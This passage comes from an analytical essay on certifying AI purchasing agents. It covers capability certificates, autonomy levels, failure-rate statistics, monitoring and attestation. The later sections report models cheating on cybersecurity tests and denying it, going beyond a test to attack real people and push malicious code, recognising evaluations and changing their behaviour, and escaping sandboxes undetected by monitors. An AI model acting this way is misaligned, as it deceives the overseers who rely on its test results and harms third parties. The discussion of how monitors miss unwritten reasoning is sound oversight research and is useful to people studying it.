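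Zhou recognises the problem and separates bounded tools, such as web search, from unbounded ones, such as running code. An entry for an unbounded tool is accurate but gives little idea of what the agent will do with it. Such a tool can even make other entries misleading. The payment tool may block payments above €2,000, but a program the agent wrote could contact the payment service directly if it had network access and the right key.

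Zhou suggests either confining such a tool to a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, or monitoring it as it runs. Zhou argues that full monitoring would take at least as much computing as the agent itself, because the monitor would have to repeat the agent's work. The supplier doesn't need full monitoring, because it mainly wants to know that no program the agent writes can spend money. A sandbox without network access or payment keys ensures this whatever the program does. For an agent that writes code, a description of the sandbox is therefore more useful than a list of its programs. In the Index, only nine of the 30 agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation.

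Memory causes the opposite problem, because the credential stays valid when perhaps it should not. Over six months, the purchasing agent might store so many favourable notes about one shop that it stops comparing prices. A malicious web page might also plant a note that a supplier's bank details have changed. In both cases the agent behaves differently, even though the auditor tested the same model and tools. Hashing the memory would catch these changes, but the firm would then need a new credential after almost every task.

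It may work better to treat stored text according to who can edit it. A file that only the developer can edit seldom changes, so the hash can cover it. If the agent can edit a file, each edit should go into the log, and the credential should disclose the rules for editing, such as whether text from a web page can enter memory without a person's approval. Otsuka and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an agent with a file called SOUL.md that holds its lasting values and goals. If an agent can rewrite such a file, a hash from the day of certification will soon be out of date, and counterparties should treat the agent's standing instructions as unknown.

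### The capability-bound certificate

Zhou applies the separation in a "capability-bound certificate", which extends X.509, the certificate format websites use to identify themselves to browsers. The right-hand column shows invented values for the purchasing agent.

| Field | Contents | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent's unique name | purchasing-agent:0417 |
| Parent | The party directly above the agent | The firm |
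| Public key | The key for checking the agent's signatures | A long number |
| Model binding | Provider, model and version | One named version of a commercial model |
| Skills manifest | Each tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions | Browser, email and payment tools |
| Trust constraints | Highest access tier, levels of sub-agents, allowed models, rate of requests | Purchasing systems only; one level; one model; 60 requests a minute |
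| Reproducibility | How closely a repeat run should match the original | Approximately |
| Validity | Start and end dates | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Signature | The signature of the party that issued the certificate | The firm's signature |

The hash of the tool list combines four facts about each of the agent's *n* tools:

H = SHA-256(canonical({(identifierᵢ, versionᵢ, hashᵢ, permissionsᵢ)})), for i = 1 to n

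To compute a canonical hash of an agent's tool list, software first sorts the list and writes it in a fixed format, so the same tools give the same hash regardless of the order in which they were installed. For ten tools, the calculation took about five microseconds on an Apple M2 computer, which is fast enough to repeat before every action.

For an open-source tool, the inner hash covers the source code. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description (the name, the version and the format of requests and replies), so it stays the same when the code changes. The model binding has a similar limitation, because it consists of names and version numbers that the provider assigns. For closed components, the certificate therefore shows only that somebody approved a description. This affects many products, since 23 of the 30 agents in the Index are fully closed-source.

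When an agent asks for access to something, such as the firm's payment account, the software goes through four phases:

1. Chain integrity: the chain of certificates must start with an issuer the verifier trusts, every signature must be valid, and no certificate may grant more than the one above it.
2. Capability binding: the hash of the agent's current tool list must equal the hash in its certificate.
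3. Trust constraints: the agent's access tier must cover the thing it has asked for.
4. Revocation: nobody may have withdrawn the certificate.

If any phase fails, the software refuses the request.

Suppose an employee installs a chat tool so that the agent can negotiate with suppliers. The agent then tries to make a €300 payment for printer paper. The signatures are still valid, so the request passes the first phase. In the second phase, the software hashes four tools instead of three, gets a different result and refuses the payment, even though the payment doesn't involve the chat tool. The firm can remove the tool or issue a new certificate. Whoever signs the new certificate should first consider that the chat tool lets strangers send text directly to an agent that can spend money.

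Zhou staged a similar change in a working system, where the check detected that a research agent had a tool outside its list. OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account, did not detect the tool because it establishes an agent's identity but does not cover its tools.

It is less clear what happens if the employee later removes the chat tool. Zhou's formal rule denies access as soon as the list changes, and the old certificate cannot become valid again. The four phases, however, check only the current list, so an agent could add a tool, use it, remove it and pass the next check.

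The comparison also needs an accurate tool list. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, a proxy, a program placed between the agent and its tools, checks each call. The shelving supplier cannot see these calls. It can check the signatures, but the tool list comes from the buyer's side, so the supplier has to trust whoever runs the proxy or ask for separate proof of what is running.

### What developers publish now

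The AI Agent Index shows how much developers disclose about their agents, mostly voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were prominent, publicly available and able to do most of a task unaided. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, 13 were business platforms and five were browser agents. The researchers used public information to fill in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The Index describes the market on 31 December 2025, so some entries will be out of date.

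The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. In the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found none for 135 of 240 entries, or 56%. Business platforms had the most gaps in these fields (66%) and chat assistants the fewest (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public, and the company may well have done tests that it has not published.

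Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on risks and testing) that covered the agent itself. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it does not cover the tools and memory that a developer adds later.

Even good documentation describes a product rather than how one customer has set it up. The shelving supplier could learn that a platform offers an email tool, but not whether this firm has switched it on. The Index gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents. HubSpot provides the model and the surrounding software, the customer configures the agent, and neither can see everything the other has contributed. A full disclosure for one instance would need signed statements from both. The shelving supplier may not even know to ask for a disclosure, since 21 of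 the 30 agents had no documented practice of revealing by default that they are AI.

### Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another, has the nearest thing to a standard disclosure document. Google released the protocol in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

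An Agent Card is a file that an agent's operator normally publishes at a fixed web address. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which others can reach the agent, the formats it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and tags. The provider's name is optional. A "capabilities" field is also required, but it covers protocol features, such as sending partial results, rather than capabilities in Zhou's sense. The specification's sample card, for an invented route planner, lists one skill for avoiding traffic and another for drawing maps. It does not mention the planner's model, its source of map data or any sub-agents.

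The omission is deliberate. Under a principle called "opaque execution", agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, and without needing access to each other's memory. A company can therefore offer an agent to customers and competitors without disclosing how it was built, which probably helps explain why more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

Even a complete card, though, contains almost nothing about an agent's architecture. The protocol also requires a card only from agents that accept tasks. In the shelving order, a sales agent at the supplier would need one, but the purchasing agent that contacts it, whose disclosure is the one needed, would not.

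Signing the card is optional, but checking a signature can expose a forger who has copied a trusted company's card and replaced the address with their own. The Agentic AI Foundation has described signed cards as a form of identity verification. Ghumare, writing on the foundation's website, says that signing does not establish identity, because the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A signed card can also contain hidden instructions aimed at the model that reads it.

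Agent Cards can hold more information. The format allows extensions, and an operator can serve a longer card to callers who have logged in. Zhou proposes using an extension for the capability-bound certificate and the hash of the tool list. A2A agents could then stay opaque to casual visitors while disclosing more to counterparties with a reason to ask.

### Trade secrets and attackers

Many developers would object to disclosing this much. Zhou accepts that a full tool list can reveal which proprietary tools a company uses, along with its model version and rate limits. The purchasing firm also has reason to worry, because the sample credential states that its agent can pay up to €2,000. A supplier that learns this has less reason to sell the shelving for €1,700.

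Disclosure can also help attackers. Someone who knows the exact model version can test hidden instructions on their own copy until they work, and the tool list shows what an attacker would gain by hijacking the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents.

Hiding an agent's permissions and spending limits protects it more than hiding its model family, because permissions and limits are much harder to guess. An attacker guessing the model family has only three likely candidates, and careful questioning might narrow them down further. In Zhou's tests on nine models, a simple measure of shared words was fairly good at telling whether two answers to the same question came from the same model, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect. An agent with its own standing instructions would be harder to match. Secrecy also puts counterparties at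 a disadvantage, because a supplier that does not know the model version cannot tell whether a newly discovered weakness affects its customer's agent.

Both objections are convincing reasons not to publish the full details, but they are weaker against showing them to an auditor and showing a supplier only what it needs.

### Selective disclosure with BBS+ signatures

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly distinguishes all the attributes an agent has in a given setting from the subset it reveals for a particular check. Ordinary signatures make it difficult to reveal only a subset, because blacking out even one line of a certificate invalidates the signature. In the basic version of Zhou's design, the supplier needs the complete tool list to recompute the hash.

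BBS+ is a signature scheme that lets the holder show part of a signed document. The issuer divides the certificate into entries, such as the model, the hash of each tool and the expiry date, and signs them all with one signature. When the supplier asks for evidence, the agent's software selects the entries to show and computes a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed a certificate containing them. The supplier checks the proof against the issuer's public key and learns nothing about the other entries.

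The agent can also prove facts about hidden entries. In the shelving order, it could prove that its spending limit is at least €1,700 without revealing the actual limit of €2,000, and that its model is on an approved list without naming the model. A further proof shows that its current tools match the hidden hash, so adding a tool still invalidates the credential.

In Zhou's test, an agent showed six of a certificate's 16 entries. Creating the proof took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8. Checking an ordinary certificate chain took 0.097 milliseconds, so the private version is about 142 times slower to check. Most of the extra time comes from BBS+ itself, since checking a certificate with nothing hidden still took 12.3 milliseconds. The delay is too short for someone buying shelves to notice, but it might matter to a large marketplace, because one processor core could check about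 70 proofs a second, compared with about 10,000 ordinary chains. Proofs about hidden values, such as the spending limit, would add to these times.

With these tools, the firm might divide the eight fields as follows.

| Field | What the supplier sees | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Proof that the model is on an approved list | The exact version |
| Fine-tuning | Whether tests covered the fine-tuned model | Who did it, and the test results |
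| Standing instructions | A hash | The full text |
| Tools and permissions | The payment tool, and proof that the limit covers the order | The full list |
| Memory | Whether the agent keeps quoted prices | What it stores and who can change it |
| Sub-agents | One, which cannot pay | The sub-agent's own certificate |
| Runtime | The hosting company | The set-up and any sandbox |
| Logging | What the log contains and for how long | Samples from the log |

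Selective disclosure is better at showing what an agent has than what it lacks. The supplier can see the payment tool, but a hidden entry could be a tool that runs any code the agent writes. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove something about every hidden tool, for instance that each is on a list of harmless ones. Somebody would have to maintain that list and decide what counts as harmless.

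The cryptography does not determine who chooses the entries either. A developer will prefer to hide whatever looks bad. A dominant marketplace could demand every field as a condition of entry, while a small shelving supplier would probably have to accept what it was given. An agreed minimum for each type of transaction would help both sides, but they would have to negotiate it.

The issuer still sees everything it signs. A certification body that works for several competing software companies would hold all their tool lists and standing instructions, making it an attractive target for thieves. If the shelving order ends in a dispute, the supplier may need the entries that the agent withheld. The issuer may have copies, but BBS+ does not require it or the firm to hand them over.

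## Functional disclosure: what an agent can do and how independently

Functional disclosure is a statement of what an agent can do, within what limits and with how much human involvement. A supplier cannot work this out from a list of the agent's components, because the same model with the same browser, email and payment tools could either draft an order for an employee to check and send or place the order itself. If a firm with six employees orders 400 shelving units, the supplier would want to know whether an employee saw the quantity before the order was sent.

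### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that has many tools but asks its user before every step has more agency and less autonomy than one that runs unsupervised with only a calculator.

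To show that the developer can choose the level, they imagine a single agent. Its model can operate a computer, and its tools let it click through programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes. The last column applies the same idea to the purchasing agent.

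| Level | User's role | The research request | The shelving order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | An employee shops and asks the agent for a price table |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over at any time | The agent collects prices while the employee writes to suppliers |
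| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes | The agent asks whether price or delivery date matters more, then orders |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles, such as a login page, and actions that need consent | The employee approves the finished order |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and press an off-switch | The firm learns of the order from the log |

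The five versions are sketches that nobody built. They show that an agent's parts do not determine its level, but not that a real agent would stay at the level its developer intended.

The purchasing agent fits different rows depending on the size of the order. For orders within €2,000, the employee is an observer. If the agent asks a manager about larger orders, the manager is an approver. A credential should therefore give a level for each kind of action, because a single level for the whole agent would mislead the supplier about one kind of order.

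The difference between approving and observing can also be small. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money once its user clicks a button poses similar risks to one that earns money unaided. An employee who clicks "approve" 80 times a day and has stopped reading the requests is close to being an observer, whatever level the certificate states.

The scale's definition of a user creates another problem for counterparties, because the user is whoever makes the initial request and may be another AI agent. The purchasing agent, for example, is the user of its price-comparison sub-agent. A firm could have a second agent approve the first one's orders and truthfully describe the arrangement as level 4 even though no person is involved, so the supplier also needs to know whether the approver is human.

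### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document stored with the agent's other details, where developers and other agents can read it. The certificate gives the maximum level of autonomy at which the agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. An agent with a level 4 certificate may consult its user more than that level requires, but not less.

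The developer first writes an autonomy case, an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed autonomy level. It is modeled on the safety case, in which engineers explain why a system is safe in a given setting. For a level 4 purchasing agent, the developer might claim that the agent never places an order without a person's approval, and support this with test logs and the payment tool's code.

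The developer then gives the case and a working copy of the agent to an outside body. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. The body runs private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case describes. If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it tells the developer, who can submit a revised agent or a revised case.

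Like Zhou's certificate, this one can become invalid when the agent gets a new tool, in this case because the tool creates new situations in which the agent ought to ask first. A change of environment can also invalidate it. The developer must then repeat the procedure, though a minor update to an approved agent could go through faster.

The tests need a way to measure autonomy, which an ordinary benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, does not provide. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark, say 90% of orders correct, and first runs the agent alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice in the round after that, and so on until it passes. The agent's level is determined by the least user involvement it needs to pass.

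This procedure suits a developer who wants to know how much help an agent needs. It is less suitable for a certificate that sets a ceiling, because the ceiling concerns what the agent does without asking. If the purchasing agent misreads pack sizes and passes only when an employee advises it on its plan, the procedure puts it at level 3, which is more reassuring than the level it would get if it read them correctly. Yet left alone, it would still place the wrong order without consulting anybody. A certifier should instead count how often the agent takes a decision that its level reserves for the user.

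### Capability scores

An autonomy level doesn't show how well an agent does its work, and the agent's own description is poor evidence of this, even when its identity is genuine. *AgentDID* cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave of how a malicious agent can attract most of the available tasks by misusing the Agent Card on which it advertises its skills.

In *AgentDID*, the issuer tests an agent before signing its credential. It sends trial queries to each tool the agent declares, then runs benchmarks that suit the agent's field. The credential records each benchmark's name and version, the score and a link to the full results. The sample credential lists an AgentBench score of 0.785, the unweighted average of four sub-scores: 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a simulated web shop, 0.68 for operating a computer system and 0.89 for lateral thinking.

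For a shelving supplier, only the web shop result is close to the job. The average could hide a bad web shop score, since an agent with 0.90 on the other three tasks and 0.44 on shopping would also average 0.785. Even the web shop score of 0.75 doesn't show how the agent fails, which is what the supplier most wants to know. The agent might miss bargains, which is the firm's problem, or order the wrong goods, which come back to the supplier as returns. None of the four sub-scores covers haggling by email. A score helps a buyer choose between agents for the tested task, but it is weak evidence about a task that can go wrong in other ways.

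If a grader accepts solutions obtained by cheating, the score also partly measures skill at getting past the grader. AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its count as a lower bound because the program that looked for cheating may have missed some. In one case, a misconfigured task was impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

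A counterparty can supplement the score with a test of its own. *AgentDID* includes a short probe, which the verifier bases on the planned task and sends just before the two agents do business. In the sample probe, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute a hash with another, all before a deadline. The supplier could instead request a mock order for 12 shelves that come in packs of four. An agent that orders 12 packs instead of three fails the test, but a correct order shows only that the agent succeeded once.

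### What clean tests can prove

An agent can pass a few trials and still have a high failure rate. In one AISI exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its internet access left on. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no failures.

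The number of trials needed for a given claim follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that *n* of them are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time therefore has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The tester chooses a small number α, usually 0.05, and rejects any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less often than that. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so with confidence 1 − α the failure rate is below

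1 − α^(1/n)

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A claim of "below 1%" requires at least 299 trials, and a claim of "below 0.1%" requires at least 2,995. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. It also applies to checks that rerun the declared model.

The 95% means that, of all agents that fail at least 1% of the time, no more than one in 20 would pass. It does not mean that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be good, because if nearly every agent that developers submitted were bad, a large share of those that passed could be bad too.

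Each further decimal place in a claimed failure rate needs ten times as many trials. Even a low rate can mean regular failures when there are many users. If a thousand firms each place one order a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about one bad order daily. Allowing for a single failure during testing also increases the number of trials needed, to 473 for a claim of "below 1%".

The formula applies only to independent trials. If a tester produces 300 orders by rewording ten, and the agent handles every version of an order the same way, the tester has run only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%.

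The trials must also resemble the agent's actual work. Trials with orders priced in euros may be poor evidence of how an agent will handle orders in dollars. Attackers make this problem much worse because they look for exceptions, and the bound applies only to the average over a set of cases. An agent with 3,000 clean trials may still be hijacked every time it visits a particular web page.

The agent also has to stay the same. Each new model version restarts the count of trials, and an agent that keeps adding to its memory will always differ slightly from the one the certifier tested. At a minute each, 3,000 trials take 50 hours of machine time, which is feasible every week, but writing 3,000 different cases and grading the results is harder.

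Grading introduces its own error. If the grader notices only half of the failures, 300 clean trials support "below 2%" rather than "below 1%".

Finally, the developer must not be able to repeat the test until the agent passes by luck. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 299 trials, so over 20 attempts it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Feng and colleagues' procedure reasonably lets developers resubmit, since they may have fixed the fault. The certificate should therefore record the number of attempts, though an issuer that depends on developers' fees might prefer to leave it out.

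### When the agent recognises the test

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, more trials and better grading do not help. Trials without failures then put an upper limit on the agent's failure rate in tests, but not on its failure rate in use.

Models' awareness of being tested has become a practical problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of frontier models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. A developer could not avoid the problem by switching to a Chinese model, since Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested, as Constantin reports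 in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 tries to measure cases where its behavior does change. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. Such awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A certifier would need to know the direction and size of the effect, and cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives neither.

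In a worst case, an agent would recognise 96% of its tests and behave perfectly in all of those. Only 12 of 300 clean trials would then be informative, and the bound would rise from 1% to 22%. Getting back to 1% would take about 7,500 trials. Nobody has shown that any model behaves like this, and the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 includes fleeting suspicions as well as firm beliefs.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting but forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that told the model the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and covered only one setting.

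Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This effect may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

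Recognising a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the model takes the test to be about. This weakens the simplest version of the objection, which assumes that every model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. The certificate is still unreliable, because an issuer that cannot tell which way its results are off cannot correct them. Even experts with access to the model can disagree about what explains its behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic gave different explanations after the Mythos 5 incident for why newer models behaved better. One explanation was improved training, and the other was awareness of the evaluation.

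Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI's investigators ran simulated versions of the incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Certifiers therefore have good reason to refuse a certificate after a failed test, but only modest reason to grant one on the basis of a clean record.

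Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" samples conversations from a released model and has an unreleased one answer them, according to TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026). A certifier could do the same with a year of the firm's past orders, but it would have to imitate the suppliers' websites and replies well enough that the model couldn't tell them from real ones.

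### Monitoring in use

A certifier can rely less on tests if a monitor watches the agent while it works. The monitor, often another AI model, reads the agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes down, and can block an action or call a person. An agent that behaves well only when observed is then tolerable, as long as the observation never stops. The credential would certify an operating condition, such as a monitor checking every payment, rather than a prediction of how the agent will behave.

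This works only if the monitor can see what matters. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. One is the model's need to write down its reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning will miss whatever the model can work out without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

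AISI also told models to break out of a sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer one that AISI calls only DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

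凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A fraudulent purchase would often be hard to hide, because money has to leave an account. Slowly favouring one supplier would be much easier to miss.

### Certifying external limits

The other reply is to certify the limits around the agent. Chan and colleagues liken changes to an agent to driver training, and measures outside it to traffic lights and speed cameras. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI strengthened such limits in its own tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and redesigned evaluations. In its account of the incident, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave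 as expected".

An external limit avoids the problem of recognition because an inspector is testing ordinary software. A payment tool that checks each sum against a €2,000 limit treats the inspector's trial payment the same as a real one, unless somebody deliberately wrote it to cheat. The inspector can also read the tool's code, which is much shorter and clearer than a model. The agent must still be unable to change or bypass the limit, and the sandbox results suggest that it may be able to do so if the limit is weak.

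Some autonomy levels can become external limits too.

| Level | What the certificate promises | Can outside software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The agent acts only on request | Yes, by running no command until the user clicks |
| 2: Collaborator | The user can take over at any time | Yes for the takeover, but not for good cooperation |
| 3: Consultant | The agent asks for advice when it should | Only at fixed points |
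| 4: Approver | Certain actions wait for consent | Yes, if somebody can list the actions |
| 5: Observer | The log and the off-switch work | Yes |

Level 3 is the hardest to certify because its value depends on the agent's judgement about when to ask. Although software can force a pause after every plan, it cannot ensure that the agent mentions the doubts that matter. A level 3 certificate therefore depends heavily on tests of the agent's behaviour and shares their weaknesses.

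At level 4, the firm can make the payment tool require a manager's signature, so that approval no longer depends on the agent requesting it. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A fixed list answers this for payments, but not for everything the agent might write. An email promising to buy 400 shelving units bypasses the payment tool, and the supplier may start making them because of it.

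## Checking that the running agent matches its credential

A certification body may have tested every limit on the purchasing agent and signed an accurate credential on 1 December. If the software company moves the agent to a cheaper model on 2 December, the signature stays valid and the agent still passes the supplier's challenge, because the new set-up holds the same private key. To check whether the credential still describes the agent placing an order, the supplier needs evidence about the running system.

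Otsuka and colleagues find the same limitation in workload identity, the practice of giving each running program its own short-lived certificate. Such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content", so the supplier learns that it is dealing with a known program but not what the program will do next. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so correctly identifying the model isn't enough to predict its next action.

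### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How it works | Cost | Whom the supplier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The agent states its model and tools | Almost none | The firm, and anyone who can edit the agent's software |
| Provider's signature | The model company signs each answer together with the model's version | One signature per answer | The model company |
| Hardware attestation | A chip measures the software it loads and signs the result | Special hardware | The chip maker, and whoever controls the machine |
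| Re-running | A verifier gives the recorded input to the declared model and compares the answers | About the same as the original run | Whoever re-runs the model and whoever kept the records |
| Substitution test | A tester sends questions that different models answer differently | Often under a dollar per audit | The tester |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider proves mathematically that the declared model produced the answer | About two minutes of computing per answer, for a small model | The designers of the proof system |

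A self-declaration is weak evidence because whoever swapped the model can leave the old name in place. It has some value if the firm signs it, because a supplier that suffers a loss can then hold the firm responsible for a false statement.

A provider's signature would expose a reseller that passes off another company's model as the provider's, because the reseller doesn't have the provider's key. It would not expose a provider that secretly served a smaller model of its own, and it would not cover the tools and instructions that the software company added. In *AgentDID*, the issuer tests the agent before signing the credential by sending it a new prompt and checking the answer for a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that the model's developer plants and anyone can detect. An agent could pass by forwarding that one prompt to the genuine model, and the test would miss a later swap.

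### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer that other software on the machine should not be able to read or change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it can hide a computation from the cloud company that owns the machine and produce a signed statement of which code ran. To produce the statement, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. A verifier then compares the hash with the one in the credential. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou ranks this method above re-running because it gives a yes or no instead of a probability, but notes that most services that sell access to language models do not offer it.

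Attestation covers only the software that the hardware measured, so it misses tools the agent picks up later and hidden instructions in web pages. The supplier may also be connected to the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

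Physical attacks published since 2025 have also weakened trust in the signed measurement. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers extracted secret keys by watching a server's memory traffic, in some cases obtaining the attestation keys of fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with an attestation key can sign a false measurement. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges attestation reports on Intel's TDX system using a small, cheap board that can be installed in minutes.

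Guarding the building would not stop every attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that uses only software and lets a malicious host forge valid reports on AMD's SEV-SNP system. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports a second attack, Skyfall, that exposes data on the same system.

Chip makers offer attestation so that customers don't have to trust the company hosting their software, but that company is best placed to carry out these attacks. Attestation still gives the shelving supplier good evidence that an honest host has made no mistake and that an ordinary hacker has not replaced the software. It is much weaker evidence that a host willing to cheat has not done so.

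### Running the model again

Re-running needs no special hardware. In Zhou's design it takes four steps:

1. When the agent receives a task, its software records hashes of the input and output, the model version and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The sender and the agent both sign the record.
2. The verifier later obtains the original input and checks it against the recorded hash.
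3. The verifier gives that input to the declared model, with the same seed and settings.
4. The verifier compares the new answer with the recorded one.

The sender's signature stops a hijacked agent from inventing an input that would have led the declared model to the same answer. The agent's certificate states how closely the answer from a re-run should match the original. "Full" means identical, and "statistical" means similar enough to pass a threshold. With "none", re-running can't show whether the agent matches its credential, so the highest level of access it can get drops by one tier.

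The main measure of similarity counts the positions at which both answers have the same character:

match = (positions with the same character) / (length of the longer answer)

This measure is crude. "12 shelves" and "Order 12 shelves" mean the same thing, but the extra word moves every later character out of line, so the match is only 0.06.

Zhou tested how repeatable models' answers are by sending the same prompts many times to nine models from seven providers, with the temperature set to zero, and comparing 15,120 pairs of answers.

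| Model | Average match with its own earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

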